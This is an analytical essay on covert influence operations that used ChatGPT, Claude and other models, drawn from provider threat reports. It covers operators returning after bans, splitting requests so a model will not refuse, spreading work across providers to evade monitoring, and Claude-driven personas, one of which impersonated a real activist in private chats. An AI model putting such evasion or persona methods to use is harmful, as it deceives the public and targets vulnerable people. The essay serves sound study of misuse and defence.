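OpenAI could see from the prompts what the operators intended. The operators asked for research on Israelis who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, the country's trade union organization, and the model refused to supply personal information. In May they began writing comments critical of India's ruling BJP about the country's elections. OpenAI disrupted some of this activity less than 24 hours after it started, presumably because it was already watching the accounts.

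Meta had better evidence on reach than OpenAI, which warned that its own engagement figures might be incomplete because Meta and X had already disabled many of the accounts. Franklin and colleagues could count followers directly, and they also concluded that Meta had removed the network before it gained engagement in authentic communities. If STOIC bought some of the 2,000 Instagram followers, the real audience was even smaller. Real users who replied to the network's comments often called them propaganda.

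Neither company could see the whole STOIC operation, much of which ran on X. Meta had to guess which comments a model had written. In the same report, Meta gave advertising figures for some networks, including about $42,000 for one aimed at Moldova and Madagascar, but none in its entry on STOIC.

Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found STOIC's operation before OpenAI and Meta did. They wrote about suspicious accounts on X in February 2024 and published more in March. Meta began its investigation after reading the February work. STOIC kept replacing the accounts that platforms disabled, so it could still start a campaign in India about three months after the first exposure. Meta then banned the firm and sent it a cease and desist letter.

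### Distribution as the bottleneck

The low numbers support Nimmo's argument that operators lack an audience, not text. Spamming comments was already common before generative AI. The models made it easier and sometimes improved the grammar, but the comments still had to compete with real users' posts. The operators produced more, but there was no sign that engagement from real people rose.

Meta's May 2024 report also covered a network of 50 Facebook accounts and 98 Pages in Bangladesh, which Meta linked to people associated with the Awami League, then the governing party, and with a nonprofit. Many of the Pages posed as news outlets, and about 3.4 million accounts followed at least one of them. The operators had spent about $60 on advertising. STOIC had ten times as many Facebook accounts, and its Pages had about 500 followers. Some of the Bangladeshi followers may have been fake too, but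 that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Meta reported no use of AI in the Bangladeshi network, so its larger following did not come from using a language model.

Nimmo warned that operations like these could still reach the higher categories, especially if journalists, influencers or politicians amplified them without realizing what they were. STOIC's accounts replied to posts by prominent American figures, and a single repost by one of them could have moved the operation from Category Two to Category Five. A repost was unlikely, since the replies generally had nothing to do with the original posts. Under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music, for example, one account complained that Qatar was buying up America. But operators who post thousands of replies need only one to succeed, and five cases are too few to show how often that happens.

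A more serious problem for the argument is that models can also help with distribution. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes another network run by commercial operators in Israel, whose clients Meta did not name. They ran main accounts posing as local news sources, religious organizations and activists, along with clusters of automated accounts that used AI to write relevant comments on the main accounts' posts. The comments were meant to boost engagement so that the platforms would show the posts to more people. The operators called this method "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, over a hundred times as many as followed STOIC's accounts there.

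Meta didn't estimate how many of the Israeli network's followers were real people, or how many of them the comments had attracted. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from March describes an Iranian network that had about 41,000 Instagram followers but negligible engagement from authentic communities. So the Israeli figure doesn't prove that the method worked. If it did work, Nimmo's argument would be weaker, because it would mean that AI-written text can help attract an audience.

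### Meta's reports and what happened to them

Meta organizes its reporting around a rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior. Under its 2024 definition, people break the rule when they work together to distort a public debate for strategic ends and depend on fake accounts to do it. The rule covers conduct rather than content, so operators can break it while posting only true statements. One Russian network in the August 2026 report promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative. The rule also applies to domestic operations like the one in Bangladesh.

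This approach doesn't require Meta to decide what is true, and it makes good AI writing less of a threat to detection, because a fluent comment doesn't hide that the same people are running 500 accounts. Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's head of threat investigations, said on a press call in May 2024 that AI might let operators work faster or in greater volume but hadn't really affected Meta's ability to detect them, according to NDTV's *Meta Identifies Networks Pushing Deceptive Content Likely Generated By AI*.

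By August 2026, every network Meta was reporting had used generative AI in some form, and the company still judged its behavioral detection effective. But the report covers only networks that Meta caught, mostly through behavioral signals, so it shows only that using AI did not always prevent detection.

Meta says it has disrupted hundreds of these networks since it began reporting on them. They came from 81 countries, including 53 from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China, and targeted at least 135 countries. Unlike Anthropic, Meta says it aims to report comprehensively on the influence networks it disrupts, so readers can use its reports to count them.

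People arguing about AI propaganda often cite a separate statistic from Meta. In December 2024 Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. This is useful evidence against predictions that deepfakes would flood the election year, but weak evidence about covert operations, because fact-checkers rate false claims and many of the comments in these cases were opinions. A fact-checker could do little with a comment from a fake student praising Israel's military, and might not be able to tell that a model had written it. The statistic will also be difficult to update, because Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end third-party fact-checking in the US and replace it with Community Notes, which users write.

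Meta still publishes threat reports, but less often than it used to. Its list of them begins in September 2017. The company published monthly reports through most of 2020 and 2021, then quarterly ones until May 2025. It skipped the next quarterly report, explaining in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it was changing the format, and covered the second and third quarters together that December. In 2026 it published two reports, on 11 March and 27 August.

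Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it chose the twice-yearly schedule to match the timing of the reports it must publish under laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act. It has not given staffing as a reason, and there seems to be no good public evidence that cuts to trust and safety teams caused the change. Many people suspect that such cuts have weakened this kind of work across the industry, and they may be right.

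The number of networks hasn't obviously fallen either. Meta reported six new ones for the first quarter of 2024. It reported only three in May 2025, according to SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks*, but eight for the last quarter of that year. The August 2026 report, which mainly covers six months, lists nine, not counting those run by the groups behind Doppelganger. These counts are too noisy to settle the question, since a drop could mean fewer operations or fewer people looking for them.

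The clearest drawback of the new schedule is that reports come out later. Under the quarterly system, a network that Meta removed in early January would appear in a report by late May. In 2026 it might not appear until late August. Meta's account of a Russian network that tried to influence Armenia's parliamentary election in June, for example, came out more than two months after the vote. Meta shares leads with other companies privately, so the delay may not slow enforcement much, but outside researchers and voters have to wait for the public report.

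According to those 2026 reports, Doppelganger was still active four years after Meta first exposed it. In January its daily activity on Meta's services suddenly stopped for more than a month. It returned in March with the same crude advertisements, now aimed at Hungary before an election. Meta's systems typically block these ads before anyone sees them, which has kept the operation's reach low but has not ended it. The August report acknowledges this, and adds that disruption in general displaces threats and "rarely eliminates them".

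### Early results and later models

OpenAI dated its findings "as of May 2024", which was sensibly cautious. Three months of cases could show that access to a language model did not, by itself, make a failing operation succeed. The lack of an audience should also hold back operators with somewhat better models.

This reasoning assumes operators will keep using models as they did in 2024, mostly to write and translate material that people then posted. A model that could build an account's following, or keep up friendships through it for months, would help with distribution too. Meta said in August 2026 that it had not yet seen threat actors use AI agents extensively at scale. It expected the agents to bring a "qualitative shift" and thought defenders' current advantage would probably not last indefinitely.

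The 2024 cases also contain almost none of the one-to-one persuasion that OpenAI's old framework planned to test. OpenAI mentioned only one private conversation, in which Bad Grammar's operators appear to have used the company's models to chat with another Telegram user, who seems to have been a cryptocurrency scammer.

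## Two operations that carried on after a ban or a refusal

Doppelganger's survival shows that a ban doesn't necessarily end an operation. But to replace a threshold, a ban has to set the operators back by more than the trouble of moving to another service. Two of OpenAI's cases give some idea of how big the setback is. A Russian operation called Stop News returned after OpenAI banned it, and a Chinese campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

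### The first Stop News ban

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts in Russia, which OpenAI found by following up clues in Meta's threat report for the second quarter of 2024. The people using the accounts wrote English and French articles for websites posing as news outlets in Britain and Africa, along with short comments for X. They also wrote advertising in Russian for businesses around St Petersburg, including a renovation company with no apparent connection to the propaganda. OpenAI thought a marketing company was probably running the operation.

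Much of the output wasn't political. One of the British sites seems to have covered only news, sport and culture, while another mixed such articles with criticism of Ukraine. Many of the French texts were about African music, and some accused France of mismanaging the Paris Olympics. The operators illustrated a lot of this with bright, cartoonish pictures from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. The pictures were probably meant to catch the eye rather than pass as photographs, but the posts got few or no likes.

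Most of the X accounts had fewer than 100 followers, and Meta counted 2,100 followers in total on Facebook and Instagram. Audiences that small fit Category Two on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI chose Category Three because the British sites appeared to have formed "information partnerships" with local organizations, including a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a business association in California. Notices of the partnerships appeared on the partners' own websites, which suggested that real people in several places were dealing with the operation. OpenAI said at the time that it didn't know how the operators had arranged the partnerships.

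In June 2025 VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, published a technical report with the British Foreign Office and the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *African initiative*, 2025). VIGINUM and other researchers found that the operators had likely exploited technical flaws in the organizations' websites to add the notices without the administrators' knowledge. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI accepted this finding and lowered the operation to Category Two. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, but for a year the main evidence that Stop News had reached real people was notices that those people probably hadn't written.

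The joint report also suggested who was paying. According to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, the investigators found covert links between Stop News, which they called "AI-Freak", and African Initiative, a Russian news agency. Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* reports that VIGINUM thought African Initiative had likely subcontracted the fake outlets to a web marketing company. This fits OpenAI's guess. Such an arrangement can help an operation survive a ban, because even if the ban raises the contractor's costs, the client still wants the work done and can pay for another attempt.

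### The return, with video

By October 2025 OpenAI had banned a second set of accounts working for the same operation. The users still wrote articles and posts for the Stop News brands, but they rarely made pictures. They had started making short news videos in French that praised Russia's role in Africa and criticized France and the United States.

A typical video began with a long Russian text. The user asked ChatGPT to turn it into a script, translate the script into French, and write a description and hashtags to help people find the video in searches. In the most elaborate cases, the user split the Russian script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each one, apparently to paste into another company's video generator. Some of the videos featured an AI-generated newsreader, whose appearance changed over the first half of 2025. OpenAI's models don't seem to have made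 the newsreader, and OpenAI couldn't tell which company's models did. One video had a caption with a French spelling mistake that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI inferred that the operators had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it.

The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The operation's videos did better, with about 255,000 views across the 50 on the newsreader's YouTube channel. That is an average of 5,100 views per video, though OpenAI reported that individual videos ranged from 126 to 37,000. The YouTube channel and the matching TikTok channel each had about 1,900 followers. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them, so it kept the operation in Category Two.

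Still, the operators had more or less replaced their audience. The accounts Meta removed had 2,100 followers in total, and a year later the operation had nearly that many on each of two platforms that Meta doesn't control. Some of the followers may be fake or may follow both channels, and the total is tiny. But these figures don't show that two companies' bans left the operation smaller.

It's hard to say how long the interruption lasted because OpenAI didn't say when the operators regained access to ChatGPT. The newsreader was already on TikTok in January 2025, about three months after OpenAI published its first report. VIGINUM found that the operation's websites had apparently been inactive since December, according to The Brussels Times' *French agency denounces Russian disinformation initiative in Africa*, but OpenAI described new text appearing on sites with the same branding. Both accounts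 could be accurate if the operators used the sites briefly after the ban and then focused on video.

### The campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

The second case is the "diary" that a Chinese law enforcement official kept in ChatGPT. In mid-October 2025, according to OpenAI, this user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and who became Japan's first female prime minister. The plan had six parts:

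- post and amplify negative comments about her
- attack her position on immigration, with complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents
- stir up anger about the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right sympathies
- direct anger at American tariffs, and so away from China
- spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to give advice on the plan, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of October the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which was under way by then. The report covered five of the six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia. So the refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, and possibly not at all, since the user's colleagues may not have been waiting for ChatGPT's advice.

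The user had ChatGPT edit many other reports on covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad, which Chinese officials called "cyber special operations". OpenAI searched the internet for traces of the activity the reports described.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI could establish |
|---|---|
| The campaign against Takaichi had launched a set of hashtags, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont" | Small numbers of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot used that hashtag from late October, with memes that matched the plan |
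| One province had 300 operators, and other provinces had similar teams | No confirmation |
| The teams ran thousands of accounts and posted on more than 300 foreign platforms | Matching activity on several platforms, but nothing close to a full count |
| Teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images | No confirmation, although OpenAI had previously caught users in China trying to use open-weight models for monitoring and phishing |
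| A team had built a website exposing the personal details of more than 20 dissidents | The site's name in the prompt matched the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024 |
| Operators had spread false news of the death of Jie Lijian, a dissident, with a fake obituary and gravestone | Voice of America had reported such rumors in 2023, and an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" had posted an obituary that August |
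| Thousands of malicious complaints had led X to restrict the account of Hui Bo, another critic | X had restricted the account, but OpenAI could not confirm why |

OpenAI could confirm particular actions much better than it could confirm the size of the organization. That is to be expected, because a rare hashtag is easier to search for than a staff list. A junior official may also exaggerate in reports to superiors. But several of the claims matched obscure details that OpenAI could find independently, so the user probably had inside knowledge. One X account linked some of the claims. It insulted another of the dissidents the user named, and ten months later, in November, it posted the anti-Takaichi hashtag.

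The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. Its most-watched video on one YouTube channel had four views by late November, and its most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI probably missed some of the posts, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The wider effort did little better. By the user's own figures, fewer than 150 of the more than 50,000 posts the unit had made on Western platforms got over 300 shares or comments.

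The harassment may have been more effective than the propaganda. The user reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up. The user also described other tactics, such as sending violent images to a target and putting up hostile posters near a critic's relatives. OpenAI warned against taking these claims lightly, though three of the accounts the user named were still active at the end of November.

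None of the content that OpenAI found for the Takaichi campaign seemed to come from its models. The user's reports described teams that were already using locally run models for monitoring, translation and writing, so the campaign probably never depended on ChatGPT, and the refusal probably did not push the operators to another supplier.

ChatGPT refused partly because the user happened to ask outright for a plan to smear a politician. If they had asked separately for a summary of complaints about immigration, some comments on food prices and a cartoon about tariffs, ChatGPT might well have helped with all of it. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the abuse it sees consists of requests like these, which could be innocent or malicious depending on context. It therefore looks for patterns in an account's behavior instead of judging each request alone.

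### Who else comes back

Storm-2035, an Iranian operation, returned to ChatGPT at least twice. OpenAI announced the first ban in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) on 16 August 2024, after Microsoft had exposed some of the operation's websites. The users had been writing articles for five websites and comments for X and Instagram, some for supporters of Donald Trump and some for his opponents. According to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), one user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's report proved Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's.

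That first ban came late in the operation. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network it had already removed, so the operators had carried on after one ban before OpenAI noticed them.

*Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five more accounts that OpenAI had banned by February 2025. Four were used to write for outlets associated with Storm-2035. The fifth was used to write both for one of those outlets and for IUVM, the Iranian entity that OpenAI had banned in 2024. This was the first public sign that the two operations might be connected. Some of the users spent most of their time on ChatGPT preparing English and Spanish lessons.

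Storm-2035 was back by June, posing on X as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that typical posts had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, and rates the activity Category One.

A2Z had about 150 known accounts on X and Facebook and mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan. The operation went quiet for about ten weeks and later appeared on Anthropic's service. OpenAI could link the activity there to A2Z only because Anthropic had published enough detail.

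Some operators try other models before they are banned. OpenAI found that the user behind "No Bell", the Russian operation in African media, had asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made.

No provider seems to have published the share of banned operations that return. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, and at least four of the influence operations came back somewhere (Stop News, Storm-2035, IUVM and A2Z). Four out of 40, or 10%, would be a bad estimate of the return rate. The 40 include hackers and scammers and, more importantly, an operator who returns and hides successfully looks the same in the reports as one who gave up. An operator who switches providers counts as a return only if the new provider catches them and somebody recognizes the connection.

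A provider could get a better estimate by following each banned operation's social media accounts for, say, six months. It could then report how many resumed posting, and how many of those showed signs of AI text from elsewhere. OpenAI did something like this with A2Z, which is why that case is informative. The method would miss operators who start again with new accounts, but it would allow comparisons between bans.

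### What a ban or a refusal achieves

A2Z provides the best evidence in favor of bans. OpenAI banned the operation in early June 2024, just before the European Parliament elections, and the accounts it knew about stayed inactive through those elections and the ones in Britain and France. The practical benefit was probably small, because elections were a minor part of A2Z's activity and its audience was tiny. But a similar ten-week interruption could be very valuable against an operation built around one vote.

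The interruption was so complete because the operators had used OpenAI's models for nearly everything. The models wrote biographies for the fake people, analyzed other users' posts, drafted replies and proofread them. According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), running so many accounts without AI would likely have taken a large team, but relying on a model for so many steps also made the operation unusually easy to disrupt. Stop News was harder to disrupt in 2025 because it got its scripts from one company and its footage from another. The Chinese teams could run models on their own machines, so no company could cut them off. A ban therefore works best against an operator who relies on one company for everything, and operators can learn to use several companies or run their own models.

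Bans and exposure also seem to change how operators work. VIGINUM observed that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The operators had regained access to ChatGPT by then and still made an occasional picture, so they were probably being cautious. In the Iranian case from February 2025, OpenAI concluded that one user's published articles were very likely rewritten from ChatGPT's output, possibly to avoid detection. Such precautions take time and labor, which makes the operators a little less efficient.

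Some precautions hinder investigators more than they hinder the operators. In 2024 OpenAI connected Storm-2035's websites to its X accounts because it could see the same people writing for both. After the ban, the operators tried harder to keep their lines of work separate, and in June 2025 OpenAI found only the posts on X. The fall to Category One could mean that the operation had shrunk or that OpenAI was seeing less of it.

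The refusal in the Takaichi case did little to delay the operation, but OpenAI learned a lot about it because the user kept access to the account. If OpenAI had closed the account in mid-October, it would have learned only that somebody in China wanted to smear a Japanese politician. Two weeks later, the status report gave OpenAI a hashtag to search for and a link to years of activity against dissidents. OpenAI didn't say whether it left the account open on purpose, but the case shows why a provider might sometimes delay a ban. It also shows the risk of delaying, because the user was getting help with official paperwork in the meantime.

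This kind of intelligence depends on operators continuing to use services that somebody monitors. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that malicious actors would be running their models locally by the following year, and that the visibility these reports provide would disappear. He was partly right, judging by what the Chinese user claimed. But that user still went to ChatGPT for planning and editing, and the "No Bell" user still wrote articles with ChatGPT while trying out Gemini. Hosted models are evidently convenient enough that some people keep using them even when they have alternatives and something to hide. It would be unwise to rely on this as open-weight models improve.

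### Would a threshold have done better?

OpenAI's old persuasion threshold was in force when the company first banned A2Z, Storm-2035 and Stop News in 2024, and it did nothing to stop them. A threshold would have had to be very low to make a difference, because Stop News needed a model that could translate Russian into French and shorten an article into a script. A model that can't do those things is of little use to legitimate customers.

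A threshold has an advantage over bans against operators who return to the same provider, because opening a new account doesn't give them access to a model that the developer hasn't released. Suppose a developer builds a model far more persuasive than anything else available, and competitors need eight months to match it. If the developer holds the model back, operators have to wait those eight months. If it releases the model and relies on bans, an operator who recovers as quickly as A2Z did resumes work after ten weeks, and can use the new model as soon as they get another account.

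This advantage lasts only as long as the developer's lead. Withholding a model achieves very little if an equally persuasive one is already available from a competitor or as a download. The Chinese campaign went ahead after the refusal, and it would have gone ahead whether or not OpenAI had tested its models for persuasion. Thresholds could stop an operator who can change suppliers only if every supplier with a comparable model had one, including those who publish their models' parameters. Bans have the same weakness, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to thresholds.

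A threshold would also have given OpenAI no information about who was trying to misuse its models or for what purpose. But a developer can hold back an unusually persuasive model and keep investigating the people who misuse its older ones.

The choice between a ban and a threshold hardly mattered for the operations OpenAI caught, because those operations lacked an audience. It would matter much more with a model persuasive enough to make a small audience worthwhile. Restricting that model to customers whose identity the developer had checked might be a reasonable compromise. The checks would have to be good, because the people behind Stop News were in Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer its services, and they still gained access twice.

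## A commercial influence service that let Claude run its accounts

The people behind Stop News and Storm-2035 used a model to write and translate, but seem to have decided for themselves what to post and where. A commercial service that Anthropic had banned by spring 2025 let Claude make some of those decisions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the service ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote their comments and decided which of other people's posts each account should like, share, comment on or ignore. Anthropic called it "influence-as-a-service" and the most novel misuse in the report.

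The operator ran at least four campaigns, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025). One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticized European regulation. Others supported Albanian political figures or Kenyan politicians and development projects. The accounts wrote in several languages and talked to Europeans about energy security and to Iranians about cultural identity. There may not have been a separate client for each campaign, and Anthropic said only that the clients were outside the United States. The messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic had not confirmed a link to any state.

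### From a persona to a reply

The service kept a structured record of each persona, including its political leanings, the themes it was supposed to promote and its past interactions with other accounts. When a real user posted something, Claude assessed the post based on the persona and the client's aims, then chose one of the four actions. If it chose to comment, it wrote a reply in the persona's voice and native language. It could also write prompts for image generators and evaluate the resulting images. The operator then updated the record, which helped keep the persona consistent across exchanges.

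A persona might be a retired engineer in Rotterdam who worries about heating bills. When a stranger posts a photo of a dog, the persona likes it or does nothing. When the same stranger complains about the price of gas a week later, the persona sympathizes and mentions the value of reliable suppliers. Neither response looks much like propaganda. Ignoring a post may be the most useful of the four options, because irrelevant replies like STOIC's are one of the easiest ways to spot a fake account.

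The operator also prepared for suspicion by instructing the accounts to respond with humor and sarcasm when somebody accused them of being bots.

People still found the clients, set the political aims and built the system around the model, and Anthropic describes this kind of use as semi-autonomous. Letting Claude run the accounts was also a smaller step than it sounds, because A2Z's operators had already used OpenAI's models to analyze other users' posts and draft replies. The new part was letting the model decide whether to reply.

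Anthropic usually loses sight of an operation once it goes live, but this service had to keep sending live posts to Claude, so Anthropic could presumably also see some of what real users wrote.

### Contact without virality

Anthropic found that the accounts had engaged with tens of thousands of authentic ones, probably a few hundred per persona. Nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic thought this was deliberate and that the operator wanted sustained contact in which the personas promoted moderate political views.

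The engagement figure is weaker evidence of reach than it looks. It counts the real accounts the operation interacted with, and a persona can like a stranger's post without the stranger noticing. Anthropic's summary doesn't include how many people replied, or how many interacted with the same persona more than once. The second number would be the most informative, because the operation was supposedly aiming for lasting contact. The lack of viral posts is also ambiguous, because an operation that tried to go viral and failed wouldn't have any either, though the moderate tone makes Anthropic's reading plausible.

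The operation would probably belong in Category Two of Nimmo's Breakout Scale, because it was active on two platforms and Anthropic reported no sign that its content had spread beyond the communities where the accounts posted it. But the scale measures spread, so a persona that befriends 50 people in a Facebook group over a year would get the same rating as one that annoys those 50 people for an afternoon. The friendly persona would rate higher only if one of its friends carried the message somewhere else.

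Nimmo considered measuring sentiment directly, including by analyzing the comments under an operation's posts, but objected that this leaves out everyone who saw a post and didn't react. This objection is weaker for an operation built on relationships, because the people it is trying to influence react repeatedly. An investigator could count the real users who answered the same persona in, say, three different months, and check whether their views on the client's subject had changed. Without a control group, the investigator couldn't be sure that the operation had caused any change. But the count alone would show whether the operation had made any lasting contact, which the current evidence doesn't show.

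### What the GoLaxy documents establish

Critics of low ratings often point to GoLaxy, a Beijing company that an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2010. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of the company's internal documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Vanderbilt published the documents that September.

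In the documents, GoLaxy describes a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that would follow political debates, profile individual users and produce messages tailored to them. AI personas could then appear to converse with those users. The system resembles the service that Anthropic banned, but with more data about its targets.

The best evidence of actual campaigns concerns older methods. In 2020 GoLaxy searched 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts for participants and opinion leaders in the debate over the new national security law, and used fake profiles to counter the law's critics. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that GoLaxy claimed to have found about 3,000 "key actors". During the pandemic the company used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies,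 apparently without much effect. The Hong Kong campaign predates ChatGPT by two years, so it is poor evidence about personas run by modern language models.

Other activities look more like preparation. In December 2023, before Taiwan's election, GoLaxy recommended messages that it or others could use to exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters. It also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. However, former US officials told The New York Times they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy operation in the United States.

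The main dispute is whether anyone has used the AI personas. Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson called AI-driven propaganda "operational" and wrote that GoLaxy had deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan in *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025), a reprint of their New York Times essay. But they acknowledged that the documents contained no examples of the personas' conversations. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoPro had ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically. Some of the description of GoPro comes from what appears to be a pitch to the academy's leaders, and companies tend to describe a product as finished when trying to sell it.

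GoLaxy denied almost everything, including that it had built a bot network, worked on Hong Kong or Taiwan, or answered to any government. Its denial of government ties isn't very convincing. After The New York Times contacted the company, it removed references to its national security work from its website, and former US officials said that American spy agencies had confirmed its work for Chinese intelligence. But these ties don't show that GoLaxy's product works. James Mulvenon, who has studied Chinese information operations and considers GoLaxy very important, doubted whether the Chinese could do everything they claimed.

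The GoLaxy documents are good evidence of intent but weak evidence of use. Anthropic's case is stronger on use and weaker on intent, because Anthropic saw the system working but didn't identify who was paying for it. Most of GoLaxy's dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. If GoPro was mostly a promise then, it would be much easier to build now, and a commercial operator had something similar running with Claude by early 2025.

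### The nine operations of September 2026

Anthropic published more threat reports in August and November 2025. The November report described autonomous cyberattacks by a suspected state-sponsored group. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations, including the fake newsrooms of the French agency LKM.

| Operation | Claude's main work | What Anthropic found about reach | Category |
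|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts and scores for employees' articles | Daily broadcasts on a local FM station, and pickup by local news outlets | Four |
| LKM's fake news sites | Writing articles and rewriting real ones | Little observable engagement | Two |
| Turkish firm's election platform in Malaysia | Building software to target voters and manage about 1,000 fake X accounts | No evidence of breakout; the firm's own dashboard recorded millions for one official's account | Two |
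| Staff and contractors working for Russian state media | Translating, rewriting and captioning news | From about 2,000 views of a Telegram post to text that went on air | None given |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, personas and multilingual content | Distribution by channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Three |
| Fake news for supporters of Bangladesh's Awami League | Batches of headlines, stories and image prompts | Matching videos on several channels, with no evidence of a wider audience | Three |
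| Network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist, profiling people and writing posts | Distribution through the group's own media; Anthropic could not confirm how much real engagement its other accounts drew | Two |
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets made to look spontaneous | No real audience found | One |
| Campaign directed by the UAE against the Muslim Brotherhood | Dossiers, human rights reports and testimony for a UN session | Activity on several platforms, with no confirmed public or policy effect | Three |

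Anthropic says most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and the widest real reach came through state media outlets. This supports the argument that distribution is the bottleneck, since the radio station already had listeners. The Category Three ratings seem too high, because Nimmo's definition requires breakouts on several platforms and the Bangladeshi videos had none that Anthropic could find.

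Whether models took on more of the work depends on what counts as work. Anthropic reports that operators increasingly store their instructions in files that the model reads in every session, instead of writing a new prompt each time. The UAE operator used a doctrine file to give the model the same mission across hundreds of sessions. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts and a program that requested 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Another program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. This needed little supervision, but Claude's job was still to write, and the scheduling program decided only when to post.

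In the Malaysian case, Claude helped build the system that managed the fake accounts, including the routine that made new accounts look as if they had been in use for some time before the firm used them. Ordinary software could keep running the system's routine tasks after the operator was banned from using Claude.

The MEK network was the most similar to the 2025 service, and in one respect went further. Its operators told a shared AI agent that it was a particular real activist. They had it read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, apparently without their knowledge. The operators also had Claude analyze nearly 52,000 archived messages and compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Long-term memory let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session, though a committee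 still approved work.

Anthropic rated this a Two. The rating covers the whole operation and describes its public distribution well enough, but it reflects almost nothing about the private conversations, in which each person already trusted the man they thought they were talking to. Sending political messages to a fake friend could also endanger someone in Iran, whether or not the exchange changed their mind.

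Some one-to-one persuasion isn't rated. Anthropic's chapter on surveillance describes a China-aligned operator who spoke no Arabic and used Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they came in. Anthropic treats this as surveillance, so it doesn't appear among the influence operations, although the operator was trying to persuade strangers to do something risky.

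So in most of the nine cases, people still used a model as a writer, editor or programmer. That fits Meta's observation in August 2026 that threat actors weren't yet using AI agents extensively.

### When better models could change the result

Most of the low ratings in 2024 went to operations that used a model only to write text, and more fluent text wouldn't have brought them an audience.

The reasoning is weaker when the model also chooses whom to approach and when to keep quiet. An account that replies in other people's conversations reaches their audience, but doing this well takes judgment, which newer models have more of. It also takes patience. If one employee can keep up ten convincing personas, a thousand personas need a hundred employees, and the client has to pay them for months before seeing much result. If a model does the work instead, the client mostly pays for computing,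 and an operation that was too slow to be worth running might become worthwhile. *IO Factory* (2026), a paper that simulates influence campaigns on an artificial social network, describes a similar shift from occasional bursts of propaganda to systems that keep acting over time.

None of this proves that accounts run by a model persuade people. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) studies covert AI agents on a live forum, but there is no public evidence that the 2025 service changed anyone's mind.

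Anthropic has also tested whether a model can run a campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, hugobowne's summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model outperformed earlier ones but still needed substantial human direction for most steps. It could not manage personas and networks effectively on its own. The fully trained version refused the tasks from the start, so these limits are presumably those of a version without the usual safety training.

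That result seems to conflict with the 2025 service, in which an older model made decisions for more than 100 personas. The likely explanation is that the operator had already built the difficult parts. Claude repeatedly looked at one post and one persona and chose among four actions, without having to plan a campaign or keep track of a network. A test of what a model can do alone will therefore underestimate what it can do inside a system built by a competent operator.

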